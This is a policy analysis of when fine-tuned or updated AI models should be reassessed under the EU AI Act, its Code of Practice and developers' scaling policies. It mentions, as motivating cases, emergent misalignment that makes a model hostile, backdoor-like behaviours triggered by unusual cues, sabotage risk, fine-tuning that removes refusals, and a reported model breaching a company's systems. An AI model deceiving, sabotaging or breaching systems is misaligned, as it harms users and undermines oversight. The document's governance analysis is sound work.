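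People from different professions may also see different risks. Koh and colleagues asked three medical physicists to score possible failures in a form of proton therapy. For one stage of the process, the physicists' agreement on detectability was 0.95, where 1 is perfect agreement. When the researchers added scores from three radiation therapists, agreement fell to 0.39, even though everyone had been briefed on the same scale. The physicists agreed well about severity at every stage (0.83 to 0.95), which is another reason to give severity priority.

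Some disagreement comes from uncertainty about what to score. In *A bi-institutional multi-disciplinary failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA)*, one cancer centre ranked a corrupted spreadsheet as its greatest risk, while another ranked it 15th, largely because it considered the error much easier to detect. The second centre already checked its calculations twice, and its staff may have taken this into account, although they were supposed to ignore such checks when scoring. The energy supplier could avoid this problem by scoring each failure once without safeguards and once with them.

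Agreeing on a single score in a meeting may hide a useful disagreement. In *Evaluation of failure modes and effect analysis for routine risk assessment*, staff at a British radiotherapy centre scored 34 possible failures individually, then settled on final scores together. Their individual scores differed by more than five points for half of the failures. A company that modifies a model should therefore record the range of individual scores as well as the agreed score. If the engineer scores the chance of ignoring a suicidal customer at 2 and an agent scores it at 7, the company should test for that failure.

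### When companies assess themselves

A more serious objection is that the company running the scan may benefit from a low score. Finding a major risk could mean new legal duties, a delayed release or the loss of a product. The company could avoid this without lying, because changing one rating from 5 to 4 lowers a multiplied score of 125 to 100, and nobody could easily prove that the original rating was right.

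The company can also decide not to run a scan. *Testing Failure Mode and Effect Analysis* describes a six-month trial in paediatric and adolescent hospital care. Staff proposed 19 topics but completed only eight analyses. Seven of the others were not completed because participants lacked time, and in three cases the person in charge of the unit or process thought the analysis unnecessary.

Self-assessments are sometimes cautious. The antibiotic teams mostly gave failures severity scores of 5 to 7, but Shebl and colleagues found that similar incidents in the hospitals' records had caused little or no harm. However, these teams probably had nothing to gain from a low score, so their caution is weak evidence of how a company facing new legal duties would behave.

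Outside participants would help if the company doesn't choose only friendly ones. Even for a training exercise, *A group‐based hands‐on seminar for teaching failure mode and effects analysis* acknowledges possible bias because some facilitators were affiliated with the equipment's vendor, although they didn't decide the final scores. A regulator could also require written reasons for each score and check a random sample of scans.

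Hacker and Holweg point to another incentive for careful work. The revised Product Liability Directive makes it easier for victims to establish that a machine-learning product was defective, so a company may need good records to defend itself. But a record of a danger the company then ignored would help the victim, which gives the company a reason to keep its answers vague. Standard questions about what the training data left out and who could be hurt would make vague answers harder to give.

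A regulator can reasonably believe a company that reports a major risk, since the company gains little by exaggerating. The regulator has much less reason to trust a low risk score unless test results support it.

### Effects that nobody expects

Even an honest team can list only the effects it thinks of. Shebl and colleagues compared the antibiotic teams' lists with 22 incidents that hospital staff had reported over three years. Nine were of kinds that neither team had listed, and seven of those nine involved missed doses, the most commonly reported problem. A team scanning the energy supplier's model could make a similar mistake, because the danger comes from conversations missing from the logs.

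Effects that nobody has seen before are even harder to foresee. Before researchers discovered emergent misalignment, a team scanning the insecure-code data would probably have listed insecure software as a consequence, but not hostility towards humanity.

Lists of possible failures can improve with experience. Manufacturers regularly revise an FMEA when they discover new failures, as *What MEMS Research and Development Can Learn from a Production Environment* explains. For example, a scan of any fine-tuned model should now include broad misalignment. The software in *Improving the safety of radiotherapy treatment processes via incident‐driven FMEA feedback loops* lets hospital staff match an incident to a listed failure or report it as a "new issue". But when the list became too long, staff skipped it and reported everything as new to save time. People could also skip a checklist that covers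 every known problem with AI models.

Defenders of scanning can also reply that a scan should direct testing, not replace it. Shebl and colleagues similarly advise hospitals not to rely solely on FMEA when deciding which safety problems to address first. The defenders' reply is convincing for known risks. A general safety test might contain a few prompts about suicide, but probably none from a customer who is struggling to pay an energy bill. After a scan identifies that risk, the company knows to write thousands of such prompts.

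The reply only partly addresses the problem of unexpected effects, because if the scan determines every test, the tests will miss whatever the team didn't think of. The energy supplier should therefore also run a standard set of safety tests that it can't change in response to the scan. If it can run 5,000 prompts, it might use 3,000 for distressed customers and 2,000 for unrelated subjects such as violence, fraud and weapons. Those 2,000 prompts are the most likely to reveal something like emergent misalignment, although they may seem wasteful for a customer-service model.

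### A simpler version for small firms

Hacker and Holweg recognise that many small firms can't afford a full failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), systematic comparisons with the original model and detailed audit trails. They propose that small firms which mainly customise existing models focus on consequence scanning, established codes of conduct and template-based documentation. They stress that a firm's size generally doesn't reduce its liability if the model causes harm.

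A template for the scan could fit on a page. The firm would record what it changed, what the training data contained and left out, who will use the model, the worst plausible outcome, and who outside the project has checked the answers. A firm that fine-tunes a model to sort invoices could probably complete the template in an hour.

This is a sensible way to save work on harmless modifications, but a small firm can make a dangerous one as cheaply as a large firm can. Even if the energy supplier had only ten employees, its distressed customers would face the same risk from each conversation. A small firm that relied on the scan alone would have no protection against its own blind spots. It should still test the modified model whenever the scan identifies a possible severe harm, and run at least a short standard safety test when it doesn't. The original provider or a regulator could supply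 the prompts and an automatic way to grade the answers, so that the firm wouldn't have to design its own tests.

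## Combining compute thresholds with risk assessment

A company can calculate the compute used for a modification in minutes, but that figure is a poor measure of possible harm. A consequence scan assesses harm directly, though two careful teams can reach different conclusions about the same modification. Hacker and Holweg want regulators to use both in a compute and consequence scanning (CCS) test. They base the test on a comparison of three ways to treat a modification that nobody has yet examined.

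### Three starting assumptions

Under the risk-based approach, every fine-tuned model counts as substantially modified until the company that fine-tuned it shows otherwise. The company must test the model before release, show that its risks are materially unchanged, and document the tests well enough for a regulator to check them. Hacker and Holweg think this approach fits the AI Act's focus on risk, since fine-tuning on even a small dataset can cause emergent misalignment. But they reject it because many companies that fine-tune models lack the skills or staff for such testing.

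The simplification-focused approach instead treats small modifications as insubstantial by default, even though some of them raise risk considerably, and uses a compute threshold to determine which ones are small. Hacker and Holweg attribute this approach to the Commission's AI Office. They were responding to the April 2025 draft, but the threshold they describe, a third of the original model's compute, is the one the Commission adopted in July. The rule is predictable and easy to apply, but it misses dangerous fine-tuning below the threshold and doesn't apply to retrieval, filters or system prompts.

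The CCS test keeps the compute threshold and adds a scan, and a modification can count as substantial under either one. Hacker and Holweg admit that a threshold of a third may seem too high, since very few modifications will reach it, but they consider a high threshold justifiable if companies always scan as well. The exact threshold then matters much less. Lowering it from a third to a tenth would cover a few more large training runs, but only the scan could identify a chatbot fine-tuned on hate speech with little compute.

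### The CCS test as a procedure

Hacker and Holweg don't set the test out as numbered steps, but their article implies this procedure:

1. Ask whether the company has created an entirely new model, for example by training one from scratch or distilling another company's model. If so, the company is a provider and doesn't need the CCS test.
2. If the modification involved training, compare its compute with a third of the original model's. Presume that anything above this is substantial.
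3. Scan the modification for major risks, whatever its compute. Presume that it is substantial if the scan finds one.
4. If neither condition holds, treat the modification as insubstantial.
5. If at least one holds, let the company rebut the presumption with "extensive evidence to the contrary".
6. If the presumption stands, treat the company as a provider, with the heavier duties only if systemic risk has changed significantly.

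Hacker and Holweg don't specify what counts as extensive evidence or who judges it. The obvious form of evidence is the testing that the risk-based approach would require of everyone. Under the CCS test, modifications that pass the scan are in effect presumed not to be significant, while companies whose modifications fail it must prove that theirs aren't. A company that exceeded a third of the original compute by repeating old training data could test the original and modified models side by side to show that little had changed.

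The procedure could be based on the Act's presumption about systemic risk. A provider whose model exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP can argue that the model isn't among the most advanced. According to the European Commission (2025), the provider's arguments must be well substantiated and "manifestly" call the presumption into question. Before rejecting the arguments, the Commission must send the provider a draft decision and let it respond. If the Commission accepts them, the provider must notify it again when the relevant facts change substantially. A modifier's successful rebuttal should likewise lapse if the company fine-tunes the model again.

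Safeguards would probably cause disputes. If a company disables a model's refusals by altering its weights, Hacker and Holweg treat the company as a provider "absent compelling risk mitigation", which suggests that a good filter could exempt it. The Commission rejects that kind of argument for systemic-risk models. It is clearly right to do so when the company publishes the weights, because anyone who downloads them can leave out the filter. The case for counting the filter is stronger when the company keeps the weights and controls every use of the model.

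### How the cases come out

The table gives Hacker and Holweg's classification of several modifications and the main reason for each.

| Modification | Classification | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval from an ordinary company archive | Insubstantial | The weights stay the same and the documents add no major risk |
| Retrieval from a nuclear oversight agency | Possibly substantial | The documents are sensitive |
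| Fine-tuning on well-curated industrial data | Generally insubstantial | The data raise no major concern |
| Fine-tuning on biased data or hate speech | Substantial | The data create new risks |
| Reinforcement learning from human or AI feedback | Substantial | The technique changes the weights and the model's values |
| Distillation | New model | The student is a separate model with its own training run |

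The fine-tuning cases fit the test best, because the classification depends on what the data could do to the model. Hacker and Holweg give further examples where a small dataset could be enough. Skewed demographic data might lead a model to discriminate over housing or car insurance, and a few examples of fringe content might make a chatbot produce conspiracy theories more reliably. Fine-tuning on a police force's internal data might affect people's right to a fair process. However, the harmless category could include risky data. A company's own program code would probably count as well-curated industrial data, even if it contained the kind of security flaws that caused emergent misalignment.

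For retrieval, Hacker and Holweg add a condition that isn't part of the CCS test. A scan of the maintenance assistant with outdated manuals would show that workers could die, yet Hacker and Holweg classify the modification as insubstantial. They argue that the model evaluations a provider must run would often compare the assistant's answers with its documents, so an answer that repeated an obsolete instruction would pass. Liability law gives the company a better reason to choose the right manuals. Their argument about which duties would help is sensible, but it means a major risk isn't always enough to make a modification substantial. The exception for nuclear documents would change little, because Hacker and Holweg expect such systems to count as high-risk under the Act anyway.

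They assess reinforcement learning from feedback mostly by the technique used. They say it typically takes a lot of compute, and cite an estimate that training after pre-training may have made up 40% of the total for OpenAI's o1. That would be two-thirds of the pre-training compute, well above the one-third criterion. But a company customising a finished model can use far less, as AllenAI did with Tülu 405B.

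Suppose a hotel chain wants its booking assistant to be more polite. If it fine-tunes the model on 2,000 polite replies, Hacker and Holweg would generally call the change insubstantial. If it instead has staff rate pairs of replies and uses reinforcement learning to favour the more polite ones, the change falls into a category they list as substantial, even though the purpose is the same and a scan might find no major risk in either case. In their discussion, however, they let the company show through a scan and usually further tests that the risks remain stable, which amounts to applying the risk-based approach to one technique.

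Distillation doesn't go through the CCS test. Hacker and Holweg point out that a student model may reason less reliably than its teacher or invent facts more often, but when another company trains the student, their classification doesn't depend on such differences. The classification makes sense as a way to assign responsibility, because the teacher's developer may not know that the student exists, but it doesn't show that the student is riskier.

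The boundary between distillation and fine-tuning is also unclear. Pacchiardi and colleagues count distillation as a form of fine-tuning. The s1 model, which learned from a Google model's worked answers, could be classed as either a small fine-tune or a distillation. Classing it as a small fine-tune would lead to a scan, while classing it as a distillation would make its developer a provider without a scan. A regulator would do better to assess what the student model learned to do in both cases.

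### Other ways to combine the two

A regulator could instead use compute as a screen and test only the modifications above the threshold. If the test results then determine which modifications are significant, the outcome is the same as under a rule that requires both high compute and a major risk. The only difference is that screening costs less, because companies below the threshold never have to run the tests.

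Both rules would exempt a company that used a lot of compute to train a model without changing it much. A low-compute modification could never count as significant under either rule, however dangerous it was. The rules would therefore cover fewer modified models than the Commission's one-third criterion, which already misses dangerous low-compute modifications.

Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest that a large enough behavioural change could be "one criterion amongst others" for treating a modified model as new. They don't say what the other criteria should be or how to weigh them. If behavioural change were sufficient, their approach would resemble the CCS test with measurements in place of a scan. If it were only necessary, a regulator could still decline to treat a model as new, even if it behaved very differently, because the modification used little compute. They expect direct testing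 to be moderately burdensome unless researchers find good proxy metrics. Such metrics could also improve the CCS test, for instance by adding a limit on quantisation, which compute doesn't measure.

The Act already provides two ways to classify a model as posing systemic risk. A model can qualify through the compute presumption, or the European Commission can designate it if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. The Commission can do so on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. Hacker and Holweg cite the Act's designation criteria as an example of how to correct a compute threshold when it misclassifies a model.

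Unlike the CCS test, designation doesn't depend on a company's assessment of itself, because the Commission makes the decision. The company's extra duties begin only when the Commission informs it, and the company can ask for a reassessment after six months. But designation determines which models carry systemic risk, so it wouldn't by itself make a modifier a provider. A similar power to designate modifiers would give companies more certainty than a scan, although the Commission would first have to learn of the modification.

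### How much the current wording allows

The European Commission says in its guidelines that a modifier becomes a provider "only if" the modification causes a significant change. Read literally, this makes a significant change necessary, so a company above the one-third criterion could argue that it isn't a provider because its modification didn't cause one.

A significant change doesn't necessarily make the modifier a provider, because the Commission says a modifier becomes one "only if" the change is significant. But the Commission also calls the compute criterion indicative and says it will always need to assess the specifics of each case. It could therefore find a modification significant even if the modification used less than a third of the original model's training compute.

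Some commentators read the text flexibly. Endal and colleagues treat significant change as the main rule and conclude that modifications below the threshold could also qualify. Technology's Legal Edge, a law firm's blog, explains that the Commission will judge significance case by case and generally presume it when a modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute.

The European Commission's FAQ suggests the opposite, as does a Commission spokesperson quoted by The Stack, who said that businesses making only a small modification "should not be unduly burdened".

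Announcing a second criterion in advance would be fairer than acting against a company that had relied on these statements. The Commission could add one when it revises the guidelines, and it has said it will keep looking for other easily assessed criteria for generality and capabilities. Hacker and Holweg would prefer a delegated act, which would carry more authority than guidelines, and suggest amending the AI Act to give the Commission a mandate for one.

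### The cost of an either-or rule

An either-or rule finds more of the significant modifications but also raises more false alarms. As a hypothetical example, suppose companies make 10,000 modifications below the compute threshold in a year, 100 of which are significant. Suppose also that a scan flags 80% of the significant ones (its sensitivity) and correctly clears 95% of the others (its specificity).

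The scan finds 80 of the 100 significant modifications. It also wrongly flags 5% of the other 9,900, which is 495. Of the 575 flags, only 80 are right, or about 14%. The general formula is:

Share of flags that are right = sp / [sp + (1 − c)(1 − p)]

Here s is the sensitivity, c is the specificity and p is the share of modifications that are significant. The share of flags that are right depends heavily on p. If only 10 of the 10,000 modifications were significant, fewer than 2% of the flags would be right, but if 1,000 were significant, 64% would be. A regulator would therefore need a rough idea of how common significant modifications are before making every flagged company a provider.

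A second-stage test can remove most of the false alarms. Suppose each flagged company compares its model with the original, using a test with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity. If the test's errors are independent of the scan's, it would confirm 72 of the 80 significant modifications and cut the false alarms from 495 to about 25.

| Rule for the 10,000 modifications | Significant ones found | False alarms | Share of flags that are right |
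|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold alone | 0 | 0 | – |
| High compute and major risk both required | 0 | 0 | – |
| CCS test without rebuttal | 80 | 495 | 14% |
| CCS test, then testing of flagged models | 72 | 25 | 74% |
| Testing of every model | 90 | 495 | 15% |

With an imperfect test, the risk-based approach (last row) produces as many false alarms as the scan alone, because even a good test wrongly flags many models when companies apply it to thousands of harmless ones.

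Testing every model would also be expensive. If a scan costs €500 and a test €20,000, scanning all 10,000 models and running the 575 follow-up tests costs €16.5 million. Testing all 10,000 models costs €200 million and finds 18 additional significant modifications, at an extra cost of about €10 million each. That would be hard to justify if the additional cases were chatbots that gave slightly worse advice about bills, but easy if one of them helped someone release a pathogen.

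The best compromise is probably to require tests for every modification of a model with dangerous capabilities, whatever the scan finds, and to use the scan to decide which other modifications to test. Missing a modification to a dangerous model could do the most damage. If 500 of the 10,000 modifications started from such models, testing all 500 would cost €10 million.

Such a rule would also limit the damage from bad scans. The second stage can correct false alarms, but it can't recover the 20 significant modifications that the scan missed. If companies scored themselves generously and sensitivity fell to 40%, the scan would miss 60. Random checks would help estimate how often the scan misses significant modifications but would find few of them. In the original example, the scan clears 9,425 modifications, so testing 500 of them at random would find only about one of the 20 it missed.

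The assumption that the errors are independent is probably optimistic too, because both the scan and the test could easily miss a hidden behaviour that appears only after an unusual cue.

### Certainty for companies

The CCS test gives companies less certainty than a compute threshold. A company can run the scan before training, but a regulator may later disagree about whether a risk was major. If the regulator decides after an accident that the company should have counted as a provider, the company could face a fine even if it assessed the modification honestly.

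Classifying modifications by technique avoids some of this uncertainty, because a company always knows whether it is using reinforcement learning. But regulators could get much of the same benefit from a short list of purposes and types of data that automatically make a modification a major risk, such as removing refusals, training on hate speech or adding detailed knowledge about weapons. For modifications the list doesn't cover, they could promise not to fine a company for a wrong classification if it had carried out a documented scan and the standard tests in good faith. The company would still have to take on the provider's duties once the regulator corrected the classification.

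Endal and colleagues offer companies two options in the meantime. The conservative option is to treat any adaptation as a possible trigger and keep documentation and summaries, even if the law may not require them. Under the pragmatic option, a company assumes that it has provider duties only if the modification clearly alters the model's behaviour, generality or risk, or exceeds the compute threshold. This is close to the CCS test, although the practitioners warn that a company may need stronger justifications if someone challenges its decision. They recommend a risk and impact assessment for every change under either option.

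Their article supports much of Hacker and Holweg's diagnosis. It calls the compute threshold of limited use because companies may struggle to measure compute and because modifications that use little compute can change risk considerably. But it leaves open whether such modifications bring new duties under the Act, so it doesn't endorse the CCS test as a statement of current law.

They also point out that providers of models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply with the Act. A company that substantially modifies one of these models before then may become a provider while the original provider still has no documentation to share. The CCS test would make this more common because it would turn more modifiers into providers.

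False alarms would be especially hard on small firms. A €20,000 test could easily cost more than the fine-tuning itself, and a firm might abandon a harmless product because it couldn't afford the test. Hacker and Holweg's lighter route for small firms makes the scan cheaper but doesn't address how they would pay for a rebuttal. Shared tests from the original provider or the regulator would help most at the rebuttal stage.

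### Duties between full provider status and none

Hacker and Holweg also propose changing what happens after the test. At present, a modifier either becomes a provider or has no duties for the model under the Act's general-purpose rules. They would replace this with two tracks of intermediate duties, and use the CCS test to sort modifications between them:

- **Track A, for substantial modifications.** The company must evaluate before release whether the change significantly alters the model's risks to public safety, fundamental rights or systemic stability. The effort should be proportionate.
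- **Track B, for minor modifications.** The company doesn't have to test the model before release. It must analyse the consequences internally, document the change and comply with ordinary liability law.

Hacker and Holweg present these as intermediate duties, but Track A would be stricter in one respect than the basic provider duties are now, because it would require a risk assessment. Under the basic duties, the company whose fine-tuned model falsely accuses a law professor would have to publish a summary showing that it had trained on news reports, but it wouldn't have to look for false accusations or stop them. A Track A evaluation could uncover the problem before release. The proposal should also specify what a company must do if the evaluation finds problems, which Hacker and Holweg don't do.

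Track A seems too light for systemic-risk models because an evaluation before release can't replace a provider's continuing duties, such as reporting serious incidents. Regulators should keep those duties for modifications that significantly change systemic risk and use Track A for other modifications.

The two tracks would make the false alarms of an either-or rule more tolerable. In the example, all 575 flagged companies would test their models, and the 478 that passed would move to Track B. The other 97 would already have done much of the evaluation that Track A requires. A company flagged by mistake would usually have to run one test instead of taking on a provider's full duties.

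Track B depends much more on the courts. Under national liability law, the injured person usually has to prove that the company was at fault, which is difficult when several companies have worked on the same model. The Commission withdrew the proposal for an EU AI Liability Directive, which Hacker and Holweg want revived. In the example, the 20 significant modifications that the scan missed would all be on Track B, so the people they harmed would have to rely on national liability law.

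## When developers reassess their own updated models

Developers also keep changing their own models, but the European Commission doesn't treat the results as new models. It counts any change made by the provider, or on its behalf, after the start of the large pre-training run as part of the same model's lifecycle. The Commission chose this broad reading because developers distil, quantise and merge models as they work, which makes it hard to tell where one model ends and the next begins.

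The same training can have different legal results depending on who does it. An outside company that further trained DeepSeek-V3 using more than a third of its original training compute would become a provider. If DeepSeek did the same, it would still be the provider of one model. It already has a provider's duties, so the only question is when it must assess the model again.

An original provider whose model starts below 10²⁵ FLOP must still track compute throughout the model's lifecycle, because later training counts towards the total. If it trained a model with 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP and later added 1.5 × 10²⁴, the total would create a presumption of systemic risk and the provider would have to notify the Commission. An outside company that added the same amount would not become a provider.

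Providers of models with systemic risk must assess and reduce that risk throughout the model's lifecycle. The Commission expects them to combine continuous measures with more thorough ones at regular intervals and before key decisions, but leaves the details to a code of practice.

### Triggers in the Code of Practice

The Code of Practice is a voluntary way for providers to show that they comply with the Act. Providers who don't sign it must explain to the AI Office how else they intend to comply. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out the safety and security commitments, which apply only to models with systemic risk.

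Before releasing such a model, a signatory carries out a full risk assessment. The signatory identifies the systemic risks, analyses each one and decides whether they are acceptable. If they aren't, it adds safeguards and repeats the assessment. It then explains its reasoning to the AI Office in a Model Report.

Under Measure 7.6, the signatory must update this report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its case for accepting the risks "has been materially undermined". The measure lists five examples of such grounds:

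- One of the conditions that the signatory itself listed in the report has occurred.
- The model's capabilities, propensities or affordances have changed materially, or will do so.
- The model's use, or its integration into AI systems, has changed materially or will do so.
- A serious incident or near miss has involved the model or a similar one.
- New developments, such as much better testing methods, suggest that the earlier assessment was materially inaccurate.

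Affordances are the means a model has to act, such as access to a web browser or a company's servers. The Code lists examples of what might cause the second kind of change: further training after pre-training, additional tools and more inference compute (the compute a model uses to produce its answers).

These grounds cover significant modifications much better than the one-third criterion does. If a developer's own model became hostile to users after a little fine-tuning on insecure code, the developer would have to update its report because the model's propensities had changed.

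A signatory may have to update its report on a model it hasn't changed. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that an unreleased OpenAI model breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models. If OpenAI already had a similar model on the European market, the breach would be a reason to reconsider that model's risks.

When a signatory deliberately changes a model in a way that requires an update, it must complete the full risk assessment and the updated report before releasing the new version. When an update is required on other grounds, the signatory has a "reasonable amount of time" to complete them. It normally gives the AI Office the updated report within five business days of approving it. The signatory may take up to 15 more business days if it supplies an interim report and the AI Office considers it to be acting in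 good faith. The AI Office may therefore see the full analysis only after customers have started using the new version.

### Six-monthly updates and lighter treatment

Signatories must also update the report at least every six months for their most capable models on the market. Each of these updates requires a full risk assessment, although Samwald and colleagues let signatories reuse any earlier work that is still appropriate. A signatory can skip the update in any of three cases:

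- The model's capabilities, propensities and affordances haven't changed since the last report.
- The signatory will release a more capable model within a month.
- The model counts as "similarly safe or safer" for every systemic risk the signatory has identified.

According to the Wikipedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the third exception applies only if a model performs similarly on benchmarks to one that already complies with the Code and resembles it in other ways, such as architecture. Usually only a company comparing its own models has this information. A model that qualifies also doesn't need an independent external evaluation, and its provider doesn't have to publish a summary of its Model Report.

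This is a sensible way to treat a slightly smaller or faster version of a model that the provider has tested thoroughly. But a version that no longer refuses many harmful requests could still score as well as the original on ordinary benchmarks, so the comparison should include safety tests for each systemic risk. It should also use the fully assessed model as the baseline.

Between full assessments, signatories run lighter tests, often automated, at trigger points they choose and justify in advance. Possible triggers include the passage of time, an amount of training or inference compute, and wider user access. Compute is more useful here than in the one-third criterion because it is only one of several reasons to run a lighter test, and the results can lead to a full assessment.

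### Effective compute

Some developers had rules for reassessing updated models before the Code existed. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, a model needed comprehensive testing if it was "notably more capable" than the last model to undergo it. Either of two changes was enough:

- The model's performance on automated tests in risky domains had risen by the equivalent of a fourfold increase in effective compute.
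- Six months of fine-tuning and other improvements had accumulated.

Effective compute expresses better performance as the extra training compute that would have produced it. The increase can be written as:

K = C* / C₀

Here C₀ is the training compute of the baseline model, and C* is the compute at which a scaled-up version of that model would match the new one's performance. Suppose the baseline used 10²⁵ FLOP and scores 60% on a set of coding and science tasks, and its scaling trend predicts 70% at 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A new model reaches 70% with 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP because its developers used better data and methods. Training compute has doubled, but effective compute has risen fourfold, so the new model needs comprehensive testing. If the score had stayed at 60% despite the additional compute, effective compute wouldn't have risen.

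Effective compute accounts for how efficiently a developer uses FLOP, which a raw FLOP count ignores. However, the developer can calculate it only after measuring the model's performance, so it can't serve as a simple threshold to check before training. The result also depends on which tasks the developer chooses and how well the scaling trend holds. Anthropic planned to track effective compute during pre-training and described how to do so as an open research question.

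Anthropic had no precise way to measure gains from later fine-tuning, prompting or scaffolding, so it used a six-month time limit instead. A major improvement could therefore come two months after the last comprehensive test, before the limit required another. The company's Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of the policy, could order a test earlier. Effective compute also doesn't measure a model's propensities.

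The policy did account for modifications by other people. Anthropic tested models without their safety training and included a margin in case someone made a model more dangerous, either by modifying it through Anthropic's fine-tuning service or by stealing and modifying it. Anthropic acknowledged that the effects of such modifications were very difficult to estimate. It also warned that a model might be unable to pass the required safeguard tests if Anthropic released the weights or let untrusted users fine-tune it without monitoring, since fine-tuning would probably remove the safeguards easily.

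### Anthropic's current policy

Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026. The version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July uses regular Risk Reports instead of the fourfold and six-month triggers. The company publishes a report every three to six months rather than for each new release. Each report covers all its publicly deployed models and any internal models whose risks significantly exceed those it has already reported on.

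In two cases, Anthropic must publish an analysis of a single model without waiting for the next Risk Report. The first is when it publicly deploys a model that it judges "significantly more capable" than every model whose risks it has already publicly analysed. The second is when it determines that a model it uses internally could pose significantly greater risks of serious misalignment or of automating research. It then has 30 days to publish.

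The new policy covers more models at regular intervals, but its test for an earlier analysis is vaguer because Anthropic gives no number for "significantly more capable". The trigger for public models also depends on capability, although the analysis itself can cover propensities. If an update made a public model more deceptive but no more capable, this rule wouldn't require an analysis before the next Risk Report, which could be up to six months away. The Code has a stricter trigger for changed propensities. Anthropic deals with legal requirements in separate documents, so the gap in this policy doesn't mean it ignores them.

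### OpenAI's two frameworks

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers any new or updated deployment that could plausibly reach a dangerous level of capability not addressed by existing safeguards. OpenAI tracks whether its models could help with biological and chemical weapons, carry out cyberattacks or improve AI systems themselves. A model has High capability if it significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm, and Critical capability if it creates a new kind of threat.

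The framework applies to every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release, and to incremental updates and distilled models "with unexpectedly significant increases in capability". It can also apply when OpenAI changes only how people can use a model, for instance by releasing the weights, letting customers fine-tune it or adding significant new features. These changes require a new assessment if the existing reports on capabilities and safeguards no longer reasonably apply.

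OpenAI normally requires no extra safety measures when it fine-tunes, distils or quantises a model that it has already found to be below the High level, unless it has reason to believe that capability has increased significantly. There is a reasonable case for this exemption, because OpenAI tests for dangerous capabilities with a version of the model that almost never refuses, so losing refusals wouldn't by itself give users access to any ability that the tests hadn't covered. The exemption becomes less useful as models improve, though, because it doesn't apply to models derived from one that has reached High. Axios reports that OpenAI thinks its Astra model may have reached a critical threshold in cybersecurity, and even a small loss of safeguards in such a model could matter a great deal.

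OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026 to explain how it meets its legal duties. The Preparedness Framework, which it was rewriting in August, remained its main approach to the most serious risks (OpenAI, 2026). The *Frontier Governance Framework* largely follows the Code's triggers but is looser about the six-monthly update. OpenAI decides every six months whether to update the Model Report, and considers an update unnecessary if the model's *capabilities* haven't materially changed. The Code's corresponding exception also requires that propensities and affordances haven't changed.

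OpenAI might still update the report for a change in propensities, because it accepts the general rule that it must do so when its case for accepting the risks no longer holds. But the narrower exception could lead staff to check only capabilities at the six-month review. The document also serves as OpenAI's framework under California's SB 53, but contains no test for when a model is "substantially modified".

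### From Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6

Anthropic's decision about Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 shows how difficult these judgements can be. The earlier version of its policy, which was still in force, required a detailed safety case for any model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company. Anthropic (2026) concluded that Opus 4.6 didn't reach this threshold, but admitted that the threshold was becoming hard to rule out confidently and that doing so required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

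Anthropic therefore didn't rely only on its conclusion that Opus 4.6 was below the threshold. It also published a new sabotage risk report, which examines the risk that the model might deliberately undermine the people or organisations that rely on it. Anthropic had promised at the launch of Opus 4.5 to write such a report for every later frontier model that clearly exceeded Opus 4.5's capabilities, and it applied this commitment to Opus 4.6.

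Judging whether a model is clearly better than its predecessor is easier than judging whether it could replace a researcher, because the model and its predecessor can take the same tests. The promise also used Opus 4.5 as a fixed baseline, so small improvements could add up until they required a report. Under the July policy, the baseline can move whenever Anthropic publishes a risk analysis, including one in a system card, the document developers publish about a model when they release it. A brief analysis could therefore raise the threshold for requiring the next detailed one.

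The promise still left Anthropic to decide what "clearly exceeding" meant. It also covered only more capable models, so an update with the same abilities but worse propensities would not have required a sabotage report.

### An update with no training

Without any additional training compute, a developer could give an existing systemic-risk model a tool for running code and let it try each problem 20 times instead of once.

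The change could still make the model much more dangerous. If each attempt to break into a test server succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is:

P = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If each attempt has a 5% chance of success (p), the chance of at least one success (P) in 20 attempts (k) is about 64%. The real gain from repeated attempts would probably be smaller, because a model that fails once at a problem often fails again for the same reason. But a user can easily tell when a break-in has worked, so one success is enough.

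| Rule | Would the change require a new assessment? |
|---|---|
| One-third criterion, if an outside company made the change | No, because training compute is zero |
| Anthropic's 2025 policy | Not through effective compute tracked during pre-training, but possibly through the six-month rule |
| Anthropic's July 2026 policy | Before the next Risk Report only if Anthropic considers this the deployment of a significantly more capable model |
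| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Yes, if the existing reports no longer reasonably apply |
| Code of Practice | Yes, before release, if the change materially undermines the case for accepting the risks |

The Code handles this case best because it names both tools and inference compute. The developer could probably keep its results on what the model knows about biology without tools, but it should repeat the hacking tests with the new tool and 20 attempts. It might also need to repeat some biology tests that involve tools. OpenAI, for example, tests whether a system can use tools to order materials for a biological weapon over the internet.

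If the developer had already tested the model with a similar tool and as many attempts, it might need no new tests. Samwald and colleagues expect signatories to consider foreseeable software and inference compute in the original assessment. OpenAI likewise tests models at their most capable settings and with the best available scaffolding. But it regards any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, because people keep finding better ways to use models. Thorough early tests therefore reduce the need for later ones but can't eliminate it.

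### Who decides that a change is material

Developers have good reasons to want discretion over when to reassess their models. OpenAI now releases improved models more often, partly because better reasoning can add abilities with less training, and it argues that it needs tests that can keep up. Intensively testing every small update would leave less time to test the updates that matter. Fixed deadlines can also reduce the quality of testing. In 2024 Anthropic finished one round of tests three days after its three-month deadline and used the extra time to get better results from the model. It then extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed work.

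Numerical triggers also depend on what developers can measure. Anthropic now believes it can't specify in advance which tests will show that a model has become dangerous. A fixed trigger could give false reassurance if it measured the wrong thing. For example, effective compute is the wrong measure for detecting a change in a model's propensities.

But the company making the judgement benefits from a lenient answer, as with a consequence scan. In doubtful cases, an internal group of leaders at OpenAI decides whether the Preparedness Framework covers a model. It also recommends safeguards, which the company's leadership can reject. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have the final say on whether a risk assessment is adequate.

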